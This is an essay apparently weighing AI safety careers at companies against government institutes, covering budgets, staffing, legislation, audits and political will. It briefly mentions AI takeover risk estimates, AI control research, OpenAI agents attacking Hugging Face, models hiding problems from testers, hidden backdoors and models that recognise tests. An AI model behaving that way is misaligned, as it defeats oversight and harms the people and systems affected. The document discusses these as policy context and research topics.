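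LessWrong users disagreed about whether the forum neglected AI governance. One user judged 34% of a sample of its AI posts clearly relevant to governance. The person who had raised the question looked at the same titles and counted 12–15%. They used different definitions, so their counts do little to resolve the disagreement.

Governments can make their workplaces familiar to researchers more easily than they can speed up lawmaking. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had never before worked at an organisation "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". UK AISI is also in London, so a researcher who joins it can keep the same friends, which the EU AI Office can't offer because it is in Brussels.

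### Access to models

Some experiments are practically impossible outside a company. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Chughtai thinks access helps most with testing dangerous abilities, building deliberately flawed models to study them, and learning how people can supervise models more capable than themselves.

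Researchers may overestimate how much access to models a company job provides. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the best models. Transformer found that access varies within companies and that some employees report having little more than academics do. A commenter on Chughtai's post wrote that company infrastructure allows larger experiments but makes small ones more inconvenient.

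Government researchers sometimes get access that most outsiders don't. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI could have refused UK AISI this access, but its own staff need it to do their jobs.

### Career prospects

Pay is the best-documented attraction of company work. Senior researchers can earn several times a government salary there. Chughtai also cites prestige, useful skills and savings that make it easier to take risks later. A reader replied that money and status are the main reason to work at a frontier company and that people should recognize this. Researchers who explain their choices in public have little reason to dwell on pay, so they probably understate its importance.

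Company jobs are also easy to try. Carlini wrote that if Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off. A nonprofit or university post, he wrote, would have committed him for two or three years. Trying a government job is harder when hiring takes months. One commenter told Akash there was "no dishonor" in staying at a company until a government offer arrived with a start date.

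A company job can also limit a researcher's later options. Chughtai warned that it might "tarnish" someone who later wanted to work in government, although he noted that many former employees had made the move. Collin Burns's brief appointment at CAISI shows that the risk is real. Former employees may also hold shares they can't easily sell, which gives them a conflict of interest long after they leave.

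### Freedom to publish

Company researchers often need approval before they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a refusal avoided some projects, which a count of rejected papers would miss.

Carlini left Google DeepMind partly because getting papers approved had become much harder. He believed the AI company he moved to would let him publish security research, but acknowledged that he had received assurances others might not get. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains that he negotiated similar freedom before starting at Anthropic in November 2025. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.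 A junior applicant would have less power to negotiate such terms.

Government researchers also face limits on what they can publish and study. UK AISI publishes unwelcome findings about powerful companies, but American officials ordered CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. UK AISI staff can't study whatever they like, either. The institute tells applicants it wants people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". That suits someone who wants to influence ministers, but not someone with a theoretical idea that may take ten years to produce results.

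### Irving's change of mind

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British institute. At the time he thought that most technical safety research fitted better inside a company, which had more computing power and closer access to frontier models.

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving gave two reasons for joining the institute. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to know about the risks that remained. He also saw a severe shortage of senior technical people working close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. The move was also "a personal relief". Safety work at a company speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer, and although he thought the benefits often outweighed the harm, he had found that argument hard to live with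 from day to day.

By 2026 Irving had decided he had been wrong about where technical research belongs. He now blames his earlier view partly on his "AI lab blinders", a phrase he calls uncharitable. Companies concentrate on the research their access makes easiest, and their staff can come to see it as the research that matters most. Irving thinks shared tastes and some groupthink narrow the range of research further. He doubts that the methods companies favour will be enough and wants independent groups to try others.

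He still thinks companies are the best place for experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models.

The history of AI safety research partly supports Irving's view. According to Chughtai, most of the promising research programmes began outside the frontier companies, which adopted them once they looked useful. His most recent example is AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered.

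Irving's change of mind is a better argument for leaving companies than for joining governments. He writes that UK AISI's work is sometimes good because the institute is part of the government and sometimes because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. A well-funded nonprofit could offer the second advantage, and Irving is now leaving to start one, though he says he is moving for family reasons. His case for government is that it can coordinate companies and other countries. He has become more optimistic about this because the range of useful actions open to governments has recently "expanded enormously".

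### Bloom's argument about political will

Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at UK AISI, argued in an online comment that the value of government work depends on political will, meaning how willing officials are to act and accept the consequences. If political will is high, governments will want to regulate AI and need to know which rules work. Researchers who have already built expertise and contacts in government can then have a large effect. Bloom concedes that high political will may be the less likely case.

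He thinks government researchers can still help even if political will is low. They can find weaknesses in a company's safeguards or its arguments for safety, which makes it easier for the company to improve and harder to ignore the problem. He also thinks government researchers have better incentives, because staff can't have significant conflicts of interest and senior staff have often turned down the chance of a company job. He wrote this while advertising jobs on his team.

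The argument can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher in a government post does 10 units of good if political will turns out to be high and 1 unit if it is low. In a company post the same researcher does 4 units either way. If *p* is the probability of high political will, the expected value of the government post is:

10 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

The government post is worth more than the company post, which is worth 4, when *p* is greater than 1/3. At a probability of 20%, the government post is worth 2.8, so the company post is better. At 50%, the government post is worth 5.5. A researcher can therefore think high political will is unlikely and still be right to choose government.

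The threshold moves a lot when the invented numbers change:

| Assumption | Government is better if the probability of high will is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 33% |
| The company post is worth 6 | 56% |
| The company post is worth 2 | 11% |
| The government post is worth 3 when will is low | 14% |
| The company post is worth 7 when will is high and 4 when it is low | 50% |
| The researcher has a 30% chance of losing the government post before achieving anything | 52% |

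The fourth row reflects Bloom's view that government researchers remain useful when politicians are not interested. The fifth covers the possibility that companies use more of their own safety research when governments press them to. The last is a warning about the American institute, where people have lost their jobs because of political interference.

Nobody can measure the real values, and people disagree about how likely high political will is. The head of CeSIA reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months. But he counts only about three who push for safety even when doing so hurts them somewhat, and Bloom's argument requires something closer to that level of commitment.

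The model also assumes that researchers can't affect political will. The head of CeSIA criticises this assumption in other people's work, because researchers can raise political will by talking to decision-makers. Even a small increase could change the answer. Suppose the probability of high will is 30%, so that the government post is worth 3.7 and is not the better option, and that 200 other people hold similar posts, each worth 9 units more if will is high. A researcher who raises the probability by a twentieth of a percentage point adds 0.9 units through those people's work, which makes the government post the better option at 4.6. Someone at a nonprofit, or a company employee who speaks out, might raise the probability just as much.

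Political will may greatly affect the overall risk from AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first estimated a 45% risk of AI takeover if the world continues roughly as it is, and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that slows development. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one forecaster's judgments, but even with the revised figure, such an agreement could cut the risk by more than half.

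Many leaders in the field now say that policy deserves more effort. At a summit on existential risk in February 2026, only 15% of those surveyed named technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources, while advocacy, policy and governance ranked near the top. The organisers had chosen whom to invite, and the question was about where to add resources, so respondents could still think technical research essential. But the head of CeSIA cites an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he attributes this partly to the higher status of research.

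Another omission is what would happen if the researcher turned the job down. Chughtai reports that far more people want to join company safety teams than the teams can hire, so the next candidate might do nearly as well. Government institutes have struggled to fill senior posts, so a qualified person who refuses one may leave it empty. This is a reason for experienced researchers to choose government, but a much weaker one for junior researchers, who face plenty of competition everywhere.

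### Arguments over company work

The model assumes that both posts do some good. Some critics believe that safety work at a company does harm, for several separate reasons.

One objection to working at an AI company is that it makes an unsafe company look responsible. Chughtai calls it "safetywashing" when a company uses safety research for publicity, whether or not the research makes anything safer. Defenders of company work answer that investors and regulators can't easily tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so if good researchers quietly stayed away, the company would look just as responsible and its models would be less safe. This is a convincing argument against a quiet boycott. Resigning publicly can damage a company's reputation, but a researcher has to work there first.

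Carlsmith tried to avoid falsely endorsing Anthropic by publishing his doubts when he joined. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them has an adequate plan. Few employees are this frank, so most can't avoid false endorsement this way.

Another objection is that safety work leaves a company's incentives unchanged. A company will pay for enough safety to keep customers and avoid embarrassing accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, companies had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. A researcher who does this work may only replace someone the company would have hired anyway. Some critics add that preventing small accidents removes the warnings that might make governments act.

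Even people who make this argument accept that it matters who does the work. A researcher who cares about catastrophe is more likely to notice that a model is hiding a problem than one who cares only about test results, who may train the model to hide it better. Acting on the point about warnings is also dangerous, because nobody can guarantee that the next accident will be small. The objection is strongest against routine product safety work and weakest against research that no company would fund for commercial reasons.

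Critics also say that safety research speeds up AI development. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also make them better products, and that studying a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for building it. Training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much easier to sell.

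Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic adds to the AI race but thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A leading company can study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation from a position of authority. He distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices. He also thinks a particular safety job can be worth doing even if the company as a whole does harm.

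The most common argument for working at an AI company is that somebody careful has to do the work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, suggested in 2024 that some company roles might be among the best for reducing risk. When Akash urged company staff to consider working in government, a commenter feared the companies would end up with almost nobody who took safety seriously. Akash agreed it would be bad if everyone left, but thought a few more people should.

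It is uncertain how much safety-focused employees can achieve. Many of them, some very senior, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its leadership. But Chughtai credits employees' support with returning Sam Altman to his job after the board removed him in 2023. Employees evidently have power when most of them agree, but a safety team is a small minority of the staff.

### Arguments over government involvement

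Sceptics of government say politicians are short-sighted. Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, who don't vote in the next election. Governments have handled public debt and climate change badly for similar reasons. Supporters can point to politicians who have acted anyway, such as those who created UK AISI before any disaster. But an institute costs little, and governments have yet to show that they would give up substantial economic growth to reduce these risks.

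A related fear is that governments will militarise AI. They regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while building thousands of nuclear weapons, and they may similarly restrict AI companies while racing to develop military AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of American national security professionals in which one respondent warned that without a clear assessment of the risks, safety would continue to come second to "rapid development and deployment".

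Defenders reply that regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions. A government can fund weapons without regulating companies, so opposing regulation wouldn't stop its army from using AI. Slower commercial development might also slow military projects, which depend on the same basic research. This is an answer to the case against regulation, but a researcher who joins a government institute still has to consider who will use the results, since a test of how well a model can hack, for example, is useful for both defence and attack.

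Others worry about bad laws. American environmental laws of the 1970s now delay some of the clean energy projects that environmentalists want, and AI laws could similarly outlive their purpose. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, takes the prospect of very powerful AI seriously but prefers light regulation because he expects hasty rules to lock in mistakes. The head of CeSIA thinks the two of them disagree mainly because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the probability at 1% can wait for better evidence, while someone who puts it at 50% will accept a clumsy law.

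The strongest reason to involve governments is that only they can bind every company. A company that slows down voluntarily may lose to a less careful competitor. Although Carlsmith chose to work at Anthropic, he thinks the only defensible reason for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will build it otherwise. He proposes stopping everyone until people know how to build it safely, which Anthropic can't do alone.

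The EU can keep a model off its own market, and the United States can restrict its own companies, but neither can control what a Chinese developer does in China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, therefore depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Researchers at companies and nonprofits could work out how to verify such an agreement, but officials would have to negotiate and enforce it, and would need colleagues who could tell whether the other side was cheating.

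## What greater government engagement would require

To make more use of AI safety research, governments need staff who understand it and some means of acting on it. Among the main public bodies, UK AISI lacks legal powers, the EU AI Office lacks specialists, and CAISSI lacks money, a legal basis and control over what it publishes.

Most of the detailed plans for change are American. Think tanks with very different politics have estimated what a larger institute would cost, and members of both parties in Congress want to establish it in law.

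### Money

Reports of the American institute's budget range from $10 million to $55 million a year because the larger figure covers AI work across NIST, the institute's parent agency. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year, which ended on 30 September, and provided "up to" $10 million for the institute. A letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

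The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, because NIST spread the loan over two financial years. The figure is a fair measure of the money available in 2026, but agencies usually must repay such loans within five years. NIST had already repaid about a fifth of this one by November 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security. On IFP's schedule, the loan ended in September 2026, which leaves the $10 million that ABC News reported in November.

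The same difference explains why ABC News reported that UK AISI's budget was about eight times its American counterpart's, while Transformer, which counted the loan, reported that it was almost six times as large. Both put the British budget at $80–90 million a year.

The only figures available for all three bodies are for start-up funding, and even those cover different periods. The American sum was for one year, and the EU's pays for an office with many duties besides safety. Staff numbers are a better guide to how much each body can do.

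| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up money | $10 million | About $125 million (£100 million) | About $60 million |
| Recent yearly budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | $80–90 million | No comparable figure |
| Staff | 20–30 | About 250 | 140–180, with over 40 in the safety unit |

The gap is much wider relative to each government's budget. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match UK AISI's share of the British government's budget.

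The Trump administration has asked for more money for the institute. NIST's 2027 request would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026) give $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, apparently because they measured the increase from the 2026 total instead of the slightly higher 2027 base. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, and a House version would cut it to $725 million. Growing the institute while the laboratories lose money could make the increase hard to defend inside NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

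### What each proposal would buy

A rough sum shows how little $10 million buys. Suppose the institute spends 70% of it on staff, and each person costs $300,000 a year including benefits and overheads:

0.7 × $10,000,000 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 23 people

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, put the actual staff at 20 to 30, which is close to this estimate. The assumed cost may be slightly low. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200 and estimates a full cost of about $350,000 per person, while *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* estimates $342,000. At IFP's figure, $10 million would pay for about 29 people.

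The table applies the same sum to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Cost per year | Staff it could pay for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 allocation | $10 million | 23 | Enacted |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 47 | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
| IFP's "limited" institute | $26 million | 61 | Think-tank proposal |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 63 | Before Congress |
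| *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | $59.2 million | 138 | Think-tank proposal |
| IFP's "equipped" institute | $84 million | 196 | Think-tank proposal |
| Mahmood | $50–100 million | 117–233 | Think-tank proposal |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | 233 | Draft bill |
| Federation of American Scientists' national centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 156–362 | Think-tank proposal |

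The estimate probably overstates the staff of the larger institutes, which would spend more on things other than staff. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* plans for 100 people because it sets aside $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing.

IFP built its estimate from the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave the institute. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running evaluations and following AI progress would cost $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would go on sharing findings and dealing with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million on bringing in outside expertise. Support staff, computing, contracts and overheads would make up most of the remaining $32 million. With only $26 million, the institute could run basic tests for the worst risks but would have to neglect many of its other tasks.

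All the think tanks want at least $50 million a year for a fully working institute, and the administration asked for about half that. The think tanks' agreement is not independent evidence that $50 million would be enough, because their estimates rely on similar assumptions about pay and IFP checked its numbers against UK AISI's staffing.

### Technical staff

American pay limits are less of an obstacle than they look. The ordinary federal salary cap of $195,200 is almost the same as UK AISI's top salary at current exchange rates, and bonuses can raise an American official's pay to about $250,000. NIST plans to pay less than it could. Its request for 34 new posts includes salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for the scientists and engineers. Mahmood reports that the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Britain has shown that a government can recruit people for far less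 than companies pay if it hires flexibly and offers enough posts for newcomers to join a strong team.

Mahmood proposes a hiring power for "Highly Qualified AI Experts", copied from one the Pentagon already has. The head of an agency, or its chief AI officer, could hire up to 20 people without the normal procedures and pay them above the normal scale. Twenty experts would nearly double CAISSI's staff. Congress would have to create this power. The House committee's more cautious bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the institute may hire, and its sponsor withdrew an amendment to remove the cap because he didn't yet know the right number.

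Mahmood also suggests a part-time reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their company jobs. This would suit CAISI badly, because a company employee could end up testing a rival's unreleased model, though it might suit an agency that needs help installing software.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests employing researchers outside the civil service. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which is a private organisation that works for one agency under a long contract. The best known is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. Such a centre sets its own pay, recruits like a company and can let researchers publish, which might attract those who dislike both civil service rules and corporate secrecy. A pilot would cost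 a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo's model for the full version is a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

Recent centres took about 18 months to set up. The law requires the sponsoring department to have enough in-house expertise to judge the centre's work, so the laboratory would add to CAISSI without replacing it, and Congress would have to fund both.

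### Secure computing

Some tests require a copy of the model, including its weights. A government that holds a frontier model's weights becomes a target for foreign spies, and if it also tests the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, spies have reason to steal the test questions too.

In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that a secure test facility needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train a single model in 2024. Protecting the facility would be the expensive part, because it would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attack by a hostile state. According to the memo, no existing data centre or AI company meets that standard. Until the facility is ready, the institute could borrow classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories.

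The US government has little of this equipment now. In 2025 the military command for the Middle East bought 28 advanced chips for classified work, and its chief data officer boasted that he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as many. Mahmood wants secure data centres with at least 100,000 chips, mainly for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI. That is about 200 times what the Federation thinks safety testing needs. An institute that waited for the larger project could be delayed by years, and it would use very little of the facility once it was built.

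### A legal basis

No government bill to put UK AISI into law was before Parliament in late 2026. In the United States, the House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would write the US institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would also rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the administration has since changed the name on its own.

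The bill authorises a maximum, and Congress decides separately each year how much to spend. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise the maximum to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer explains that House rules stop a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. The bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president, and it lapses if it hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

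Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit AI models. The bill would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats oppose that provision, which according to Transformer all but ended the bill's chances in the present Congress, though its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

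Some members of Congress have talked about moving the institute to another department, because Commerce exists to promote business. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. The Pentagon knows more about military uses, but Anthropic's dispute with it shows why a company might not want to give it an unreleased model.

A law would make the institute harder to abolish, but it would protect the institute's independence only if it also covered appointments, dismissals and publication. The committee's bill reportedly covers the institute's existence, name, budget and staffing.

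### A right to information from companies

The American proposals differ on whether CAISSI should be able to compel companies to hand over information, as the EU AI Office can. Mahmood wants companies to voluntarily send CAISSI confidential reports about future AI development. The Federation of American Scientists asks the White House to study whether existing emergency laws are enough, or whether the government needs compulsory incident reports backed by subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence).

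*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* goes further and proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and subpoena power, which would investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. Its model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up after a 2021 executive order. In 2024 that board published a report on a Chinese attack on Microsoft's cloud service, blaming the company for a "cascade" of avoidable errors. But when it investigated attacks on telephone companies, some firms became reluctant to share information and it couldn't compel them to, which supports the case for legal powers. The board had finished only three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

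Companies will object that a public body could leak their secrets. Under the proposal, companies that cooperate would be protected from liability, and the board would leave trade secrets out of its reports. Voluntary reporting avoids the objection, but companies with something embarrassing to report are the least likely to report it.

### Freedom to publish and access to decision-makers

NIST promised Congress that with the full funding increase, it would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without the increase, it would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. It earmarked $5 million of the new money for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. Officials halted the institute's publications later in the year. Congress could now hold NIST to its targets or make the money conditional on meeting them.

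The think tanks have focused on reports to policymakers. Mahmood suggests sending the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional committee leaders a quarterly report on international AI competition, with a classified annex. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* proposes quarterly reports to Congress, with unclassified versions for outsiders. A fixed schedule would help because officials would have to explain a missing report.

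The Federation of American Scientists proposes a law making the institute's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. That would address the institute's lack of influence over the export controls of June 2026. It would also give presidents a stronger reason to choose a director they can rely on politically. The British equivalent, Jade Leung's double role, depends on the people involved and could end with a change of government.

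Companies have most of the access to officials in Brussels. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### Reports and audits under the new laws

Governments can also create work for safety researchers without hiring them, by requiring companies to publish reports and submit to audits. Three American states have done so, as the trade news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster described in 2026. The White House has asked for similar measures but has not made them compulsory.

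| Measure | Start | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Submit to an independent audit every year from 2028 |
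| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

When a company publishes its framework, researchers who can measure a model's hacking skill can check whether the company added the safeguards it promised. Government staff also have to judge whether companies' incident reports are complete. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has far more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI agents. A researcher who offered to help such an office would probably face less competition than in Washington.

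Audits will need the most people. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the accord's deadline for auditors. If each company took a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the audits would need 36 people, more than CAISSI has on staff. All of them would have to understand frontier models and have no stake in the company they examine.

The accord's timetable is also awkward, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have hired their auditors. ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' promises. An auditor may find it hard to deliver bad news when the company selects and pays it and there is no agreed standard to work from. Safety researchers could help by writing the missing standards, which would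 specify what an auditor must see, what counts as a failure and who has to be told.

The state laws are more secure because they are binding, but Congress could override them. A company that expects this has little reason to do more than the minimum to prepare for the Illinois audits. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

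### Changes for researchers and their funders

Researchers would have to produce more work that officials can use immediately, such as a test that another laboratory can repeat, a draft clause or a two-page answer to a minister's question. Such work rarely earns academic credit, so employers and funders who judge researchers by their papers would have to count it too.

People who may want a government job later need to plan for it. Mahmood points out that federal ethics rules usually require recruits to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which is difficult if the shares aren't publicly traded. For senior researchers, a former employer's promise to rehire them would reduce the risk of accepting a post they might lose for political reasons.

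American law generally forbids outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary, so funders can't close the pay gap directly. They can pay for people on loan from universities and nonprofits, and for training in policy and auditing. The EPIC Act, which members of Congress have introduced twice, would also create a NIST Foundation, a charity that could take money from philanthropists and companies for fellowships and joint projects. IFP supports it, but says Congress should still pay for the institute's core work. The foundation would need strict rules about donors, since an AI company could otherwise help pay for the people who test its models. It would also revive the dispute over whether funders choose which experts governments hear from.

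Auditors need the same protection. If donors cover part of an audit group's costs, the group can more easily stop working with a company that restricts it too much. METR is already funded this way, but new audit firms will probably depend on fees from a few clients.

Funders are often reluctant to support several groups that do similar work, but some duplication is useful in policy because officials are more likely to believe a warning they hear from several independent people. The signatories of ARI's letter include the safety groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. OpenAI has separately asked policymakers to give the institute more money. Groups this varied can easily agree to support a budget request, but they would find it much harder to agree on a subpoena power.

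### Is political will the bottleneck?

Campaigners often argue that governments already know of useful safety measures and lack only the political will to adopt them, and there is good evidence for this. For example, the administration's AI Action Plan supported having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, but by mid-2026 the United States still did not require all of them to do so.

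The institute's budget is another example, limited largely by a lack of will. IFP's full plan costs about as much as one F-35 fighter jet. By IFP's figures, NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion account, or $770 million. They could provide the extra $74 million by moving about a tenth of that, without waiting for Congress. Other laboratories would lose that money, and the leaders haven't judged the institute worth the loss.

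The export controls on Anthropic suggest that governments need capacity as well as will. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Officials were quite willing to act, but they had no legal way to demand a particular fix, limit access for a few weeks or order an independent test.

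Britain and the EU face different obstacles. Britain has the best-staffed institute, but its government has declined to pass strict rules, so what it lacks is political will, not capacity. The EU had enough will to pass the AI Act but began enforcing it with a small evaluation unit, so its main problem is capacity.

Technical capacity can also make a government more willing to act. UK AISI's tests gave ministers an independent reason to take Claude Mythos seriously, but the effect was limited, because the ministers still didn't legislate.

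Some problems also require more research. IFP describes testing models for hidden backdoors as an open research problem, and nobody can yet reliably test a model that recognises the test. Greater political will could lead to funding for this work, but it would not solve either problem quickly.

The claim about political will is strongest for binding federal rules in the United States. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged in September that agreement on them was almost unimaginable that year, and more evaluators would not have changed that by December. For almost everything else, timing matters more than the choice between will and capacity. Political will can appear suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when Congress negotiated and passed a vast pandemic relief law in little more than a week. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something similar for the American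 institute. He says nothing may happen for a while, and then "somebody gets spooked, or some people get hurt", and politicians rush to expand it.

Governments need time to get trained staff and secure computers. A new research centre takes about 18 months to set up, and a secure computing facility could take as long. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. If building capacity has to wait for political will, the next frightened government would have the same choice as in June 2026, either to do nothing or to switch a model off.
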